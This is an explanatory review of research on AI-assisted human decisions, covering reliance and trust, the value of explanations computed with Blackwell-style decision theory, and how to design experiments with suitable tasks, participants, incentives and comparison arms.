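# Testing how people decide with AI, and how to visualise complex models for them

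## AI advice, explanations and what a study can test

In AI-assisted decision making, a person makes a decision after seeing a recommendation or prediction from an AI model. The practice has spread through medicine, lending, criminal justice and hiring, where full automation raises safety, ethical and legal objections but people working alone make many mistakes. The person usually sees more than the prediction. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed over 100 papers on such decisions and found systems that also showed the model's past accuracy, its uncertainty about the case, or an explanation.

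In this research, an explanation usually means any information about why a model gave an output or how the model works. It may be a chart, a highlighted input, a similar past case, a simpler model or a paragraph of text. People want explanations because deep neural networks often predict better than older, simpler models, but nobody can read the reason for an output directly from their internal numbers. The field that tries to supply these reasons is called explainable AI, or XAI.

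Suppose a doctor is looking at a scan with a suspicious shadow. A model gives the scan a risk score of 0.8, an estimated 80% chance of cancer, and a heatmap over the image marks in red the regions that raised the score most. The doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy, the removal of a tissue sample, which is unpleasant and carries some risk but usually shows whether the shadow is cancer. The heatmap could help by improving the doctor's decision, opinion of the model or understanding of it, and it can improve one of these without improving the others.

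### The person decides and the AI advises

Psychologists studied advice between people long before AI models gave any. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) defines advice as any opinion or information that an advisor shares with a decision maker about a specific decision problem. The standard experimental setup is the judge-advisor system, which *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced. The advisor gives the judge an opinion but has no vote in the decision, which the judge makes alone.

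AI researchers adopted the design, with a model as the advisor. The experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is typical. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read the explanation. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again. Researchers compare the first and last answers to measure reliance, meaning whether people follow the advice.

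In the doctor's case, the procedure would have her read the scan and record "no biopsy" before the score and the heatmap appear. If she then changes to "biopsy", the advice is the likely reason. If her first answer was already "biopsy", we can't tell from her final answer whether she relied on the advice, because she would probably have ordered the biopsy anyway. The same uncertainty applies to every case in a study that shows the advice from the start. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers and counted 46 quantitative studies that presented a recommendation without asking for a decision first, and 14 that asked for one. They also point out that asking first is less realistic, because advice rarely arrives after the decision outside the laboratory.

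Another limit of laboratory experiments, noted by Kämmer and colleagues, is that participants normally get advice from an anonymous source with whom they share no past or future, and decide within minutes. A doctor who works with the same model every day has time to form an opinion of it, and may distrust it if it once misled her.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people respond to AI advice in this arrangement, using ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, including skin cancer diagnoses and the detection of lesions during colonoscopy. The AI was correct 77% of the time, and person and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When they disagreed and the AI was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When they disagreed and the AI was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. On these averages, people rejected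 correct advice (under-reliance) in about 14 of every 100 cases and followed wrong advice (over-reliance) in two or three.

Researchers often attribute such errors to two psychological tendencies. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of examining the case oneself. Berger and colleagues think the risk of it is greatest when people know that the AI generally outperforms them and have little time, like a doctor with forty scans left to read.

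Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm, even one that is more accurate than the person. The doctor shows it if she would act on a colleague's advice but dismisses the same advice from a model.

An error rate alone does not establish either tendency. People also give too little weight to other people's advice, so the 34% may come from people's attachment to their own first answers and have little to do with algorithms.

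### Trust, reliance and understanding

Reliance is behaviour that an experimenter can observe, whereas trust is an attitude. Vereschak and colleagues found that only 22 of the 83 papers they reviewed defined trust, and those 22 used 11 different definitions. They recommend the definition by the automation researchers Lee and See, who describe trust as an attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Vereschak and colleagues argue that if nobody has anything to lose, the right word is confidence. An online participant who sorts pictures for a flat fee may report high "trust" in a model on a questionnaire, but the questionnaire probably has not measured the attitude a doctor would need to rely on a score when a patient's health is at risk.

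Understanding is harder to measure. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes it as the user's mental model, or inner picture of how the system works. Nobody can inspect that picture, so it is more practical to test what people can do with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose two tests. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and must say what would have to change in the input to produce a different one. A doctor who understands the model could predict its score for a new scan, or name the feature whose absence would have lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.3. Spotting the model's errors is a further test,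 and closer to what her job requires.

Each of the three can increase while the others stay the same. Suppose the hospital circulates a report that the model did well in a large trial. The doctor rates the model higher on the next trust questionnaire, but she knows no more about what it responds to. Her decisions may not change either, for instance because department rules already determine what she must do at a score of 0.8. Vereschak and colleagues give the similar example of a patient who trusts a doctor's proposed treatment but cannot afford it.

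If the hospital requires doctors to justify in writing every departure from the score, doctors will probably rely on the score more, because disagreeing with it takes more work. This can happen without any improvement in their opinion or knowledge of the model.

Understanding can grow while trust and reliance fall. After fifty heatmaps, the doctor notices that the red area often sits on a small metal clip, a marker left in the body after an earlier biopsy. She can now predict that the model will give a high score to almost any scan with a clip in it. She also trusts the model less and stops following it on those scans. A researcher who recorded only trust and reliance would see both decline and might conclude that the heatmap had failed, even though it had helped the doctor understand the model, as an explanation should.

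The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when doing so gives the better expected outcome. If 80% of patients with a score of 0.8 have cancer, and the doctor has nothing else to go on, then ordering a biopsy is sound even though one in five of these biopsies will find no cancer. Many studies nevertheless count any acceptance of advice that turns out wrong as over-reliance, which penalises sound decisions that happen to turn out badly.

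### Augmentation and synergy

Even when a doctor relies on the model appropriately, the two together may do no better than the doctor or the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards. Human augmentation means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone. Human-AI synergy, which other authors call complementary performance, means that the person with the AI does better than either the person or the AI alone.

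In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, participants had to detect fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. This is augmentation, because the pair beat people alone by 14 percentage points, but not synergy, because the AI alone did better than the pair. The experimenters also tested the classification of bird photographs, using the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI. People alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%, which is synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, though the two tasks differ in more than the participants' skill.

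The right standard depends on the alternatives. If law or professional ethics requires a doctor to make the biopsy decision, the AI alone is not an option, so augmentation is the relevant standard. If the hospital could let the model clear low-risk scans alone, the hospital should require synergy before paying a doctor to review them. Recent experiments with generative AI also show augmentation without synergy on average, according to Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*.

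In the hotel task, participants who copied every answer from the AI would have scored 73%, four points more than participants achieved using their own judgement. An explanation that only made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised accuracy, and the experimenter could have reported that it "improved decisions" even though nobody had become better at telling good advice from bad. In the bird task, always agreeing with the AI would have lowered accuracy from 90% to 73%.

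### Local and global explanations

The doctor's heatmap is a local explanation: it concerns one prediction. A global explanation concerns the behaviour of the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people need local explanations to justify a particular decision, and global ones for scientific insight or for the detection of bias. Ma, whose survey covers studies up to May 2022, sorts the explanations in human experiments along the same line. The local families are these:

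- Feature attribution: a score for each input feature that states how much it contributed to the prediction; as a heatmap over an image, it is a saliency map.
- Similar examples: past cases that resemble the present one, with their labels.
- Rules: an if-then statement that covers the present case.
- Counterfactuals: a change to the input that would have changed the prediction.
- Confidence: the model's probability for its own answer.

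The global families are:

- Overall feature importance: how much each feature matters across all predictions.
- Representative examples: typical cases of each class, often part of a tutorial before work begins.
- Surrogate models: a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the complex one.
- Performance figures: accuracy or false-positive rates on test data.
- Documentation: what the model is for and how its developers built it.
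- Training data: which features the model considers and which people the data describe.

Confidence is a borderline type of explanation, as Ma concedes, because a probability helps a person decide whether to rely on a prediction but gives no reason for it. Two other types, written reasons and pictures of what happens inside a neural network, can address either a single case or the model in general.

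One heatmap with a red patch on a metal clip might be an accident, so the doctor had to see many before she recognised that the model regularly relied on such clips. A good global explanation could have shown her this on the first day. But she could not learn from a global ranking of features whether the clip affected her current patient's score.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to evaluate an explanation, which differ in whether people take part and in how closely the task resembles the real one.

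Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task. Doctors would read scans with the score alone or with the score and the heatmap, and the experimenter would compare how many cancers they missed and how many needless biopsies they ordered. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, an explanation from another human, so the heatmap would also be compared with a colleague's markings on the scan. Because expert time is scarce, they also allow experts to do a shortened or partial task. Such studies can find no benefit from explanations. In a set of skin cancer decisions that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, dermatologists were no more accurate when advice came with explanations than when it came without them.

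Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task. Lay participants might see images of coloured shapes with heatmaps and predict the model's output, or choose the better of two explanations. This costs less, allows larger samples and lets the researcher control how difficult the task is. But Lai and colleagues consider it unclear whether results from crowdworkers hold for doctors or judges, because expertise changes how people use advice, and the stakes may too. They also warn about tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where human judgment supplies the correct answers. People are already good at these tasks, so AI help may do little more than make up for lapses of attention. In a biopsy decision, the tissue determines the correct answer, which neither the doctor nor the model has access to beforehand.

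Functionally-grounded evaluation computes a score without involving people. For example, a program could blank out the regions each heatmap marks in red, run the model again and record how far the risk score falls. A large fall suggests high fidelity, meaning the explanation closely matches what the model does. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard this level as most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of explanation, when a method is still immature, or when human experiments would be unethical. A heatmap can score very well without improving the doctor's decisions, for example because she was already looking at the shadow it marks in red.

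## Checking whether an explanation could improve the decision

Experiments with doctors are slow and expensive, and some have no chance of finding a large benefit. If doctors would hardly do better even with perfect use of every scan, no heatmap can help them much. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) show how to check for this before building an explanation or recruiting participants. The evaluator specifies the decision, computes what an ideal reasoner would gain from the available information, and compares that gain with what people already achieve.

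### Writing the decision down

The doctor's actions are to order the biopsy or not. The two states are that disease is present or absent, and she does not know which when she decides. A payoff function assigns a number to each combination of action and state. The signal is the information she sees before deciding, here the scan, the risk score and the heatmap. The evaluator also needs to know how often each signal occurs together with each state, and estimates this from past cases.

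In Guo, Ustun and Hullman's biopsy example, doing a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, which we can set at 0.5. A biopsy is then the better choice whenever the probability of disease exceeds 50%, so the fixed score is also the doctor's threshold for acting. A real threshold for suspected cancer would probably be much lower.

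The past cases must have known outcomes. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) requires an identifiable ground truth in any study that judges how well people decide. Hospital records, for example, confirm disease status by biopsy only for patients who had one, so the evaluator needs another source for the rest, such as later follow-up. The method may not suit some decisions at all. Guo, Ustun and Hullman accept that past data may be of little help to an investor choosing a "disruptive" start-up.

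### The baseline, the benchmark and the gap between them

Three quantities follow from this description:

- Rational baseline: R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]
- Rational benchmark: R(V) = Eᵥ[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V = v] ]
- Value of information: Δ = R(V) − R(∅)

Here u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s, and E is an average weighted by probability. For the baseline, the reasoner knows only how common each state is and picks the same action for every case. For the benchmark, the reasoner sees the signal v, updates the probability of each state and picks the best action for that case. The outer average is over all possible signals. Nobody with the same signals can beat the benchmark on average.

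Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. Doing a biopsy on every patient earns 0.30 on average and doing none earns 0.50, so the baseline is 0.50. Suppose a finding is visible on the scans of 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. Of 100 patients, 24 then have both the disease and the finding, and 14 have the finding but no disease.

| Scan | Patients per 100 | Chance of disease | Expected payoff of biopsy | Payoff of no biopsy |
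|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding visible | 38 | 63% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| No finding | 62 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The ideal reasoner orders a biopsy only for the 38 patients with the finding. The biopsies earn 24 and the other 62 patients earn 31, so the benchmark is 55/100 = 0.55 and the value of information is 0.05.

A doctor might act correctly on every finding she notices but overlook half of them. Per 100 patients, she orders 19 biopsies, which earn 12 points, and the other 81 patients earn 40.5, so her average score is 0.525. Highlighting that made her notice every finding would raise her score to 0.55, so it can add at most 0.025. Scoring above 0.55 would require new information, such as a sharper scan or a blood test, rather than a better heatmap.

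A small value of information also weakens any experiment on the decision. If participants received these payoffs as money, someone who ignored every scan would still earn 91% of the maximum. In their study of auction charts, *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms*, Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline (2025) addressed this by setting payments so that ideal use of the chart paid 35% more than ignoring it.

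### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

A program computes a heatmap from the scan and the model's prediction. An ideal reasoner who has both could compute the same heatmap, so seeing it cannot change their estimate of the probability of disease. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove this with a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem in terms of garbling, which means processing a signal, perhaps with added noise, without further access to the state (here, whether the patient has the disease). A garbled signal is never worth more than the original, whatever the prior probabilities and payoffs. The heatmap is a garbling of the scan and prediction combined. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who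 has the model's whole input.

The result depends on how much this reasoner knows. The ideal reasoner has the true probability of disease for every possible pattern on a scan and calculates without effort, which no doctor can do. Heatmaps may therefore still be useful, but whoever offers one is assuming that people fall short of the ideal, and should be able to say how. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe several ways:

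- Misinformed people take in only a degraded version of the input, like the doctor who overlooks findings. An explanation can help if it is easier to use than the input itself.
- Misoptimising people have accurate beliefs but choose with some error. An explanation may help them judge whether the prediction is right, for example if they check the highlighted features against their own knowledge.
- Uninformed people know nothing about how inputs, predictions and states go together. They have no grounds for judging either the prediction or a heatmap, and need direct information, such as the probability that the AI is correct.

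The auction study by Kayongo and colleagues shows that redundant information can help real people. Participants competed with a computer to sell an item that cost them 85 coins. The lower bidder won and received the amount they had bid. One group saw a chart of the probability of winning at each bid. Two other groups saw expected payoffs for sellers with various costs, either as curves or as a heatmap. An ideal bidder could work out these payoffs from the first chart by multiplying the profit at each bid by the probability of winning. Yet participants with the payoff charts came closer to the best possible expected payoff.

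The payoff charts saved participants arithmetic, but that was only part of the problem. Many still bid close to their cost regardless of the competition, and several reported that they preferred a likely win. In a follow-up experiment, training improved participants' bids when outcomes were certain, but the improvement disappeared when chance was reintroduced.

### Three values of an explanation

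Guo, Ustun and Hullman turn this reasoning into three quantities, of which an evaluator can estimate two before showing anybody an explanation.

The theoretic value of explanation is R(X) − R(∅), the benchmark minus the baseline when the signal is the whole input X. In the biopsy example it is 0.05. The value is the same for every explanation method because it depends only on the decision and the input. We can use it to rule out decisions on which no method would help, but not to find the best method.

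An evaluator can rank explanation methods by how much an ideal reasoner would gain from the explanation Z alone, R(Z) − R(∅). The reasoner could still gain R(X) − R(Z) from the input. Guo, Ustun and Hullman caution that this ranking may not match how well the methods work in practice. A heatmap that always marked the densest region of a scan might reveal almost nothing about disease on its own, but still help a doctor notice a finding she would have missed.

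The human-complementary value accounts for what people already use. It is R(A ∪ X) − R(A), where A stands for their decisions without the explanation. This is the gain to an ideal reasoner who knows those decisions from also seeing the input. For the doctor who overlooks half the findings, it is 0.55 − 0.525 = 0.025. If she noticed every finding, it would be zero. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the same logic to the AI's advice. A higher benchmark score shows that the advice is worth more by itself, but when AI assists a person, the joint value of the advice and the person's own information is usually what matters.

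The behavioural value is the causal effect of the explanation on people's average payoff. Measuring it requires an experiment in which two groups see the input and the AI's prediction, but only one group also sees the explanation. Unlike the other two values, it can be negative, because explanations can mislead people.

The behavioural value can also exceed the theoretic value. Imagine a doctor who scores 0.30 by ordering a biopsy for everybody. If a heatmap raised her score to 0.55, its behavioural value would be 0.25, five times the theoretic value. But she would have gained 0.20 without the heatmap by ordering no biopsies. Evaluators should therefore report the baseline beside the effect. A later section breaks down the sources of such losses.

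### What the calculation gives on real data

In the radiology example of Guo, Ustun and Hullman, the signals are chest X-rays and the state is heart dysfunction, which they inferred from two blood tests with age-specific cut-offs. With a payoff of 0.5 for no biopsy, the theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline. Explanations could therefore have improved decisions, at least with that payoff, which the researchers chose for demonstration.

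They then computed the value of each of four types of explanation on its own. Two were the feature attribution methods LIME and SHAP. The other two showed the most similar past case, one with the same predicted label and the other with the opposite label. The similar cases carried more information about the disease than the attributions, but all four explanations fell far short of the total of 0.12. A doctor who looked only at the explanation would therefore lose most of the information in the X-ray.

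A house-price example shows the effect of accounting for what people already know. An ideal reasoner who learned a house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material could cut the average pricing error by 24.2 percentage points. If the reasoner already had a human estimate, the same facts would cut the error by only 9 points. But the "human" estimates came from a linear formula fitted to real prices, so the 9-point figure illustrates the method and is not a finding about people.

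Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* with 421 online participants, who priced houses first alone and then with an AI. They labelled two of the six features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people would have trouble interpreting them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people understood. Both had an average error of about 14%, but adding the first AI's information to people's own estimates could reduce error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with only 2.0 for the second.

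Averaged over all types of explanation, the first AI reduced people's error by 6.24 points and the second by 5.96, a small difference with overlapping uncertainty intervals. The type of explanation made a clearer difference. With the first AI, participants who saw ordinary SHAP scores reduced their error by 5.88 points, about the same as those who saw no explanation (5.96). For a third group, the researchers also highlighted the features that carried information missing from people's estimates, which they had identified using estimates collected earlier. This group reduced its error by 6.94 points. The result is a proof of concept because the researchers built the missing information into the task. In a hospital, they would first have to find out what information doctors miss.

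The calculation can also show how much of an AI's advice people leave unused. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed judgments by 5,524 people on whether videos were genuine or fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total available information value, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. Judgments that people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so people left most of the information in the AI's predictions unused.

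Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied their method to two earlier experiments on text. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people looked for deceptive reviews, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they judged whether reviews were positive or negative. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The explanations in the deceptive-review experiment included a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words and, as a control, a heatmap of ten random words. If people do as well with the random words, their improvement cannot come from the model's reasons.

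Their last demonstration concerns mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a neural network through its internal computations. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. An auditor sees a prompt and one model's continuation, and must decide which model wrote it. If both are equally likely, an auditor who ignores the text is right half the time, which is the baseline. The explanation came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into 8,192 features. The language model Qwen3-14B described the features in words, and the auditor saw between one and five descriptions. Qwen3-14B also played the auditor, so this behavioural value concerns a language model's decisions, and human auditors might respond differently.

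The proof of redundancy assumes that the input and output determine the explanation. That assumption can fail here, because two models can produce the same sentence from the same prompt while their internal activity differs. Even an ideal auditor could then learn something new from seeing that activity. *Pando* (2026) gives a bound under which readings from inside a model can improve predictions of its output only if they carry information beyond the new input, the observed inputs and outputs, and the model's own stated explanation.

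### Unknown payoffs, private knowledge and images

Doctors may disagree on the payoffs, and may weigh a missed disease differently in a young patient and an old one. In the biopsy example, the value of the finding depends on these judgements. It is worth 0.126 if the threshold for ordering a biopsy is 30%, and 0.05 at 50%. It is worth nothing above 63%, because even patients with the finding should not have a biopsy, or below about 10%, because everybody should.

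Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest repeating the calculation across all thresholds and taking the lowest value. For the biopsy that minimum is zero, so it is more informative to use a range of thresholds that doctors would defend. When comparing two explanations, if one is worth at least as much as the other at every threshold, the choice of payoffs doesn't affect their ranking. A single summary score cannot guarantee a ranking that holds for all payoffs. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that two sets of judgments can tie on resolution, a measure of how well they separate likely from unlikely cases, and still support opposite decisions at different thresholds.

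The doctor's private knowledge causes a different error. She may have examined the patient or noticed something in conversation that no record contains. If she averages 0.58 over many cases when the benchmark is 0.55, she probably knows something that the evaluator left out. The evaluator can correct for this by including her unaided decisions among the signals, on the assumption that what she knows affects what she decides. In chest X-ray data, Guo, Wu and colleagues found that radiologists' reports added information to the predictions of all five models they tested, and that each model added information to the reports. The correction is only partial, because a yes-or-no decision reveals little of what the doctor knew. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) states that its version of the method also covers only the signals an evaluator has observed.

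Images can make the benchmark far too high. No two scans are identical, so a naive calculation matches each scan with its one recorded outcome, which makes the "ideal reasoner" always right. To avoid this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman group similar cases into clusters and estimate the probability of disease in each. They try between 10 and 100 clusters and reject any grouping that does noticeably better on the cases used for the estimates than on held-back cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues instead train a model to predict the state from the signals, test it on held-back cases and check whether its probabilities are accurate.

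Clustering discards detail that a doctor can see on the original scan, so she might beat the resulting benchmark. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore recommend that participants in the later experiment see the clustered information too. This is feasible for a short table of features, but a radiologist cannot read a composite of fifty X-rays the way she reads a single X-ray. For images, it is safer to treat the estimate as the minimum gain from ideal use of the scan.

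## Designing an experiment on decisions made with AI

If the calculation shows that decisions could improve, the next step is to test whether an explanation improves real people's decisions. The result depends heavily on the experiment's design. A different task can change which explanation looks best, and a benefit can disappear under different scoring.

### The task

A researcher comparing two heatmaps could have doctors decide on biopsies, or have them predict the model's risk score, a proxy task called forward simulation. Forward simulation is easier to run because nobody needs to know which patients had cancer, but it helps only if the heatmap that is better for predicting the score is also better for deciding on biopsies. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this kind of assumption with 24 photographs of meals and a simulated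 AI that judged whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients.

Participants saw two kinds of explanation, each for half the photographs. One showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and judged the fat content themselves.

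| Task and measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: share preferring it | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding: share preferring it | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

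People followed the AI's wrong advice more often when the explanation was an ingredient list. Accuracy on the proxy task did not predict this difference, and ratings from the decision task would have led a designer to choose the ingredient list. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results.

They think the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. In a follow-up consistent with this, eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which probably made them attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy experiment.

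An experiment that uses the real decision can still mislead if researchers simplify its conditions. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues found that explanations made three professional analysts more accurate at detecting fraud in online purchases. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested the same analysts and explanation methods under conditions closer to the job. Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, the actual rate, instead of 50%, and analysts could pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. The main measure was revenue lost through wrong decisions. A missed fraud cost three times the value of the purchase, and a wrongly blocked purchase cost 0.8 times its value.

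The explanations now had no detectable benefit over the model's risk score alone. With two of the three methods, analysts took about 15 seconds longer per case, yet explanations made them more confident. The risk score raised accuracy from 77% to 82% but hardly changed lost revenue, because it mostly stopped analysts from wrongly blocking purchases, the cheaper kind of error. The researchers changed several conditions at once, so we can't tell which simplification produced the earlier benefit.

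Tasks also differ in complexity. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, distinguish component complexity (how many pieces of information a person needs), coordinative complexity (how many steps the task takes) and dynamic complexity (whether the information or steps change along the way). Reading one scan takes few steps, while treating a patient over several weeks as new test results arrive is complex in all three ways. In the 127 papers they reviewed, researchers had rarely considered complexity, and most tasks had low or medium component complexity.

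Complexity could affect reliance both because people need more help with a complex task and because they find the AI's errors harder to spot. In *Guided By AI* (2024), people exploring data accepted more irrelevant AI suggestions on a hard task than on an easy one (2.97% against 1.45%). However, the AI was also less accurate on the hard task, which may explain some of the difference. An experiment on complexity should hold the AI's accuracy constant.

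### Experts or crowdworkers

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports two experiments with experts. In one, factory workers looked for defective products, and in the other, radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. The researchers randomly gave each participant an AI score either alone or with a heatmap, and found that the heatmap improved performance. Other studies have to rely on very few experts, such as the three fraud analysts.

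Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, are easier to recruit. They can also do invented tasks, such as recommending medicine to aliens, which Lai and colleagues found in two of the studies they surveyed. Invented tasks give the researcher more control because no participant has prior experience of them, but the results may not apply to real decisions. Crowdworkers are a reasonable choice for testing whether people can read a new chart.

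Participants may hand the task to a language model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. This flagged 8% of the 50 participants recruited on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Nobody could confirm who had used a language model, but a few misjudged cases could not explain so large a gap.

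Most decision experiments use multiple-choice questions, and Xu and Malkin could not tell whether flagged participants also used AI to answer those. Some may have clicked without reading. Only 67.4% of flagged participants passed a comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly.

Either behaviour hides real effects. If flagged participants do not respond to an explanation at all, a true improvement of 5 percentage points shrinks to 4.6 points when they make up 8% of the sample, and to 0.8 points when they make up 83.7%. A participant who is supposed to decide without AI but has a chatbot open distorts the comparison and may make the tested advice look less useful than it is.

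Older safeguards are no longer enough. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who failed questions such as "What color is the sky?", which any chatbot can answer. In the drone survey, flagged participants were not faster than the others, so a minimum completion time would not have caught them. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using a language model. Another problem was that 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

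Open-ended attention checks were more informative. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 41.3% of flagged participants wrote more than one word, compared with 5.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin recommend adding such questions, recording keystrokes and telling participants explicitly whether they may use AI. They collected their data before browser agents, programs that can fill in a whole survey, became generally available. In their later tests, these agents often identified themselves as AI.

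### The AI and its mistakes

With a simulated AI, researchers write the outputs themselves. Buçinca and colleagues made their simulated AI correct 75% of the time, with errors at the same six positions for every participant. This gives close control, but the researchers also write the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether an actual explanation method would produce useful ones. Invented errors may also be unusually easy or hard to spot. In one error from that study, the AI misidentified apples and beets as avocados and bacon.

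A compromise is to use a real model but select the cases. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, used a model that was right on 86% of its test data and chose cases so that exactly one prediction in every five was wrong.

Including more wrong advice gives more chances to observe over-reliance, but it can change which explanation performs better. In the meal experiment, people did better with the similar meals when the AI was wrong, and slightly better with the ingredient list when it was right. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people scored about 74% overall with the similar meals and 73% with the ingredient list. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 79% with the ingredient list and 77% with the similar meals. The two explanations would produce equal scores at an AI accuracy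 of 83%.

Researchers who include extra AI errors should report results for right and wrong advice separately, and weight them by the error rate expected in practice. People who often see an AI fail may rely on it less, and weighting cannot correct for that change.

### Pay and feedback

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies with crowdworkers. Of the 88 that described the components of pay, 47 combined a base payment with a bonus, and researchers mostly set the amounts without giving a reason.

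The bonus should match the payoffs of the decision. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as ordering a needless biopsy, a doctor should order a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 20%. An equal bonus for every correct answer would reward participants for ordering one only when the probability exceeds 50%, so the experiment would measure a different decision.

Contests are a riskier incentive. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant a €10 voucher and offered the most accurate ones another €5. Copying every answer from the AI would have scored 80%, which probably wasn't enough to win, so the prize may have encouraged people to overrule the AI. Bonuses also can't make online participants responsible for a real patient.

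Feedback after each case lets people learn when to rely on the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants go through the usual sequence of first answer, advice and final answer, then learn whether they were right and rate their trust from 0 to 10. Such feedback suits decisions whose outcomes people soon discover. The doctor gets the results of biopsies she ordered, but may never hear what happened to patients she sent home, so full feedback would teach participants more than she can learn at work.

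Giving no feedback can be equally unrealistic. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they normally learn from continual feedback and that the experiment lacked it. The researchers suggest giving participants in each arm a training period and then a performance review, and counting only the decisions they make afterwards.

### The comparison arms

An arm is one of the conditions that an experiment compares. To isolate the effect of an explanation and judge whether combining the person and the AI is worthwhile, researchers need four arms: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's advice, and the person with advice and an explanation. The AI-alone arm requires no participants, because researchers can score the AI's predictions on the same cases.

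| Missing result | What researchers cannot conclude |
|---|---|
| Person alone | Whether people decide better with the AI than without it |
| AI alone | Whether people would have done better by copying every prediction |
| Person with advice | Whether a benefit comes from the explanation or from the advice |
| Person with advice and explanation | Whether the explanation has any effect |

Buçinca and colleagues reported all four results. People alone were right 46% of the time, people with advice 68%, people with advice and explanations 74%, and the AI alone 75%. Advice added 22 points and explanations another 6, but participants given both did no better than the AI. Without the advice-only condition, the explanations would have appeared to add 28 points.

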